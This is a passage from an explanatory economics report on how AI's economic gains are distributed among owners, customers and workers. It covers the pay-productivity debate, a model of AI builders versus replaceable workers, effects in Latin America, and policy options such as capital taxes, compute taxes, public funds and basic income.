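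Conversable Economist's *Has Worker Pay Kept Up with Productivity Growth?* (2024) describes an analysis by Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank. His main correction, using the average pay of all workers, reduces the gap between pay and productivity growth. A critical review from American Compass, a conservative think tank, notes that Michael Strain, AEI's director of economic policy studies, considers the median a good measure of a typical worker's pay. Winship's average is useful for judging how much workers receive as a group, but the median better shows whether most of them share in growth.

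Economists also disagree about how to adjust for inflation. They usually adjust wages for consumer prices and productivity for the prices of everything the economy produces, which tend to rise more slowly. *The Productivity-Pay Gap and Phony Debates*, from the think tank CEPR, finds that using one price index for both barely changes the result. The Economic Policy Institute's *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings* allows for a larger effect. It attributes 80% of the gap that opened between productivity and pay from 2000 to 2014 to unequal pay and the falling labour share, which leaves about 20% for differences in price indexes.

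That article responds to Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers, who found that typical pay still tends to grow faster when productivity does. The institute replies that Stansbury and Summers don't dispute the gap between productivity and pay. By its figures, productivity had grown 73% since 1973 and typical pay about 12%. Both findings can be true, because productivity growth can push pay up while something else holds it down. If so, faster growth from AI would help typical workers but might not close the gap.

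An OECD comparison of 24 rich countries found that median pay had kept up with productivity in about a third of them. Firms in all these countries can buy much the same technology, so differences in national policies and industries probably help explain why pay lagged in the rest.

### Who has gained from AI so far

Nobody has good data on how AI's gains are split among owners, customers and workers. Customers have probably gained a lot from falling costs. The growth estimates that Wabenga Yango cites imply that the compute cost of a given amount of AI output fell by almost 90% a year in 2024 and 2025. Customers get this saving only to the extent that AI developers cut prices or improve what they sell at the same price.

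The spending is income for chipmakers and the owners of data centres. The higher rents for H100 chips suggest that owners of scarce computing equipment have done well. Most of the extra revenue that Johnston and Makridis found in industries exposed to AI went to profits.

Employees have gained less, except for the AI specialists whom developers compete to hire. Using chatbots had not raised Danish workers' earnings after two years, and Azar and colleagues found that pay in US jobs highly exposed to AI had fallen relative to pay in other jobs. Many of those exposed jobs pay well, so AI could be narrowing the pay gap between office workers and manual workers while shifting income from workers to owners.

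### Workers who build AI and workers it replaces

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model this division among workers. Most growth models treat AI as equipment that firms buy. In this one, people build it, and there are three kinds of worker:

- Replaceable workers, such as translators and customer service staff, do tasks that AI can do.
- Builders, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to make AI, but other industries want to hire them too.
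- Other workers, such as doctors and teachers, may use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

A worker whom AI can replace earns what it costs to have AI do the same work, because employers choose whichever is cheaper. As AI improves, that cost falls, and so does the worker's pay. The pay of people who build AI rises faster than output, because each of them can now produce more AI and other industries have to match what AI firms offer. The pay of doctors and teachers rises in line with output.

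The formulas are simple if the economy has only replaceable workers and builders, in equal numbers and on equal starting pay, and only builders can make AI. Let A be the productivity of AI, with A = 1 when it first becomes worth using. Relative to the start,

replaceable workers' pay = 1/√A

builders' pay = √A

Output per worker is the average of the two. The last two columns of the table show the tax on builders' pay that would prevent replaceable workers from losing anything, and the tax that would give both groups the same gain:

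| Productivity of AI (A) | Output | Replaceable workers' pay | Builders' pay | Tax to prevent losses | Tax to share gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 106 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 125 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 167 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 213 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

A government that only wants to prevent losses has to raise the tax at first and can lower it later. Early on, replaceable workers lose quickly, while builders have gained little that the government can tax. By the time AI is 16 times as productive, builders earn so much that a smaller share of their pay covers the losses. To share the gains equally, the government has to keep raising the tax, because the gap between the two groups' pre-tax pay keeps growing.

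Replaceable workers' pay may eventually recover if they can help build AI, for example by checking its training data. In one of Jackson and Kanik's examples, replaceable workers and builders contribute equally to AI production. The formulas imply that replaceable workers' pay falls to about 55% of its starting level and then begins to rise with output. AI's productivity would then have to increase sixfold before their pay returned to its starting level. If AI can also do their share of the work of building AI, the gap between their pay and builders' pay never stops widening.

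In this model, retraining translators as engineers raises the pay of those who switch but doesn't change the relative wage gap between the two occupations. The extra engineers lower engineers' pay, which makes AI cheaper and lowers translators' pay by the same proportion.

In the model, people work just as much whatever the tax, so taxing builders does not reduce output. Real engineers can work less, move abroad or take their pay in a form that is taxed less. There are also far fewer of them than replaceable workers, and in the model, the smaller the group of builders, the higher the tax rate on them has to be. Jackson and Kanik respond that the tax need not fall only on engineers. Owners of scarce chips, energy, land and data also earn more as AI production grows, so a government could tax them too.

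If a single company supplies all AI, it charges more and sells less than competing companies would. That slows the fall in replaceable workers' pay but also reduces economic output. A tax on the monopoly's profits can't cover workers' losses at first, and in a simulation it can't do so until AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when it first became worth using. Capping the price of AI at the competitive level and compensating the losers through taxes leaves every group of workers better off than under the monopoly. The model doesn't include the possibility that companies invest more in developing AI when they expect monopoly profits.

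### Gains in other countries

Profits from AI go mainly to the countries where its developers, chipmakers and shareholders are. Other countries gain mostly as users. Montes-Rojas and colleagues cite an estimate that about 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI, and that rich countries face larger risks but could also benefit more. In Latin America, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank estimate that AI could raise productivity in 8–14% of jobs and automate 2–5%. About 17 million people whose jobs could benefit lack the internet access or equipment to use AI.

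Half of all workers in a typical Latin American economy have informal jobs without legal protection, and in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras more than two-thirds do. AI is less likely to replace these workers, but also less likely to make them more productive. Montes-Rojas and colleagues model such an economy, in which registered firms import AI, informal firms use only labour, and people move freely between the two.

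When imported AI becomes 1% cheaper in the model, firms hire more registered workers if AI complements them (an elasticity of substitution of 0.8). If AI replaces them easily (an elasticity of 1.5), registered employment falls slightly and the displaced workers find informal jobs. Real wages rise in both cases, but nearly four times as much when AI is a complement.

In the main version of the model, cheaper AI reduces registered employment only when the elasticity is above about 1.35. This threshold is higher than 1, the point at which a firm might be expected to start cutting jobs, because cheaper AI also leads firms to invest and expand, which creates jobs. If customers switch easily from informal to registered firms' products, the threshold rises to about 1.88. No one has estimated the elasticity for AI in Latin America, so it isn't clear which case applies.

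In the model, wages rise in both cases, but every job pays the same wage and one representative household supplies both kinds of labour. The model therefore can't represent a bank clerk who loses a registered job and has to sell food on the street for less. Unemployment insurance may not reach informal workers, because it usually covers only people in registered jobs.

Poorer countries also have less to redistribute. In the tripling example, a government could tax the 210 in capital income to compensate households without capital. If most of that income belongs to companies abroad, a government can tax what its citizens spend on AI services, but that makes AI more expensive for the firms and workers who use it.

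### How governments could share the gains

The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that the best AI policy is to strengthen workers' bargaining position. It attributes slow wage growth to the decline of unions, a minimum wage that has lost much of its value, and other policy choices, and little of it to technology. Differences between rich countries partly support this view. But bargaining works only while employers need the workers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm replaces a clerk sooner if the clerk's wage rises. A union can win existing staff a share of the savings from AI, but it can do less for a graduate the firm never hires.

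Taxing capital income reaches the gains wherever they end up inside the country. Some AI companies support the idea. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who says the solution will involve "taxes on people like me", and perhaps on AI companies specifically. OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on corporate income and large capital gains. The usual objection is that owners will invest less or move their money abroad. The tripling example suggests that households without capital could still be better off even if output fell considerably, but a country that drives away its AI industry might lose more than that.

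A tax on compute is harder to avoid in one respect, because data centres are large and use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But it would raise the cost of using AI to find new medicines, and companies could avoid it by renting computing capacity in another country. The tax makes most sense if compute is scarce and its owners earn far more than it cost to build. If the supply can grow easily, the tax mostly reduces how much compute companies build.

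Instead of taxing capital, a government could own some and share the income. In the tripling example, a public fund that owned 43% of all capital would receive the same 90 that the tax would raise. Alaska pays each resident a yearly dividend, often between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. Acquiring the capital is difficult. Share prices already include the profits investors expect from AI, so a fund that buys shares at the market price gains only as much as any other investor. If the government takes shares without paying for them, it is taxing their owners. Giving every newborn an investment account avoids political control of companies, but the accounts grow slowly. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years.

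A basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. It would reach graduates who can't find a first job, and nobody would have to prove that AI caused their loss. But paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP, and would replace only a small part of a lost professional salary. Some people would also work less. When the non-profit OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, they worked about 1.3 hours a week less than people who received $50 a month. The reduction was modest, but people might respond differently to a payment they expected to last for life. A basic income would also depend on continued political support, which could matter a great deal if most people came to rely on the payments.

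The remaining option is to leave distribution to growth and falling prices. In the tripling example, wage-only households become 50% richer without any help, and a badly designed tax could leave them with less. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that AI capable of making wages collapse would also make prices collapse. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes prices would stay the same while wages fell. But the wages in Korinek and Suh's model are already adjusted for prices, and they still collapse if automation outpaces investment. If land or energy stays scarce, its price can rise relative to wages even as AI services become almost free.

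Averages also don't show who has to wait for the gains. British workers eventually shared in the gains from industrialisation, but by Allen's account they waited decades. A government that relies on growth alone assumes that the wait will be shorter this time, or that people who lose out in the meantime have something else to live on.
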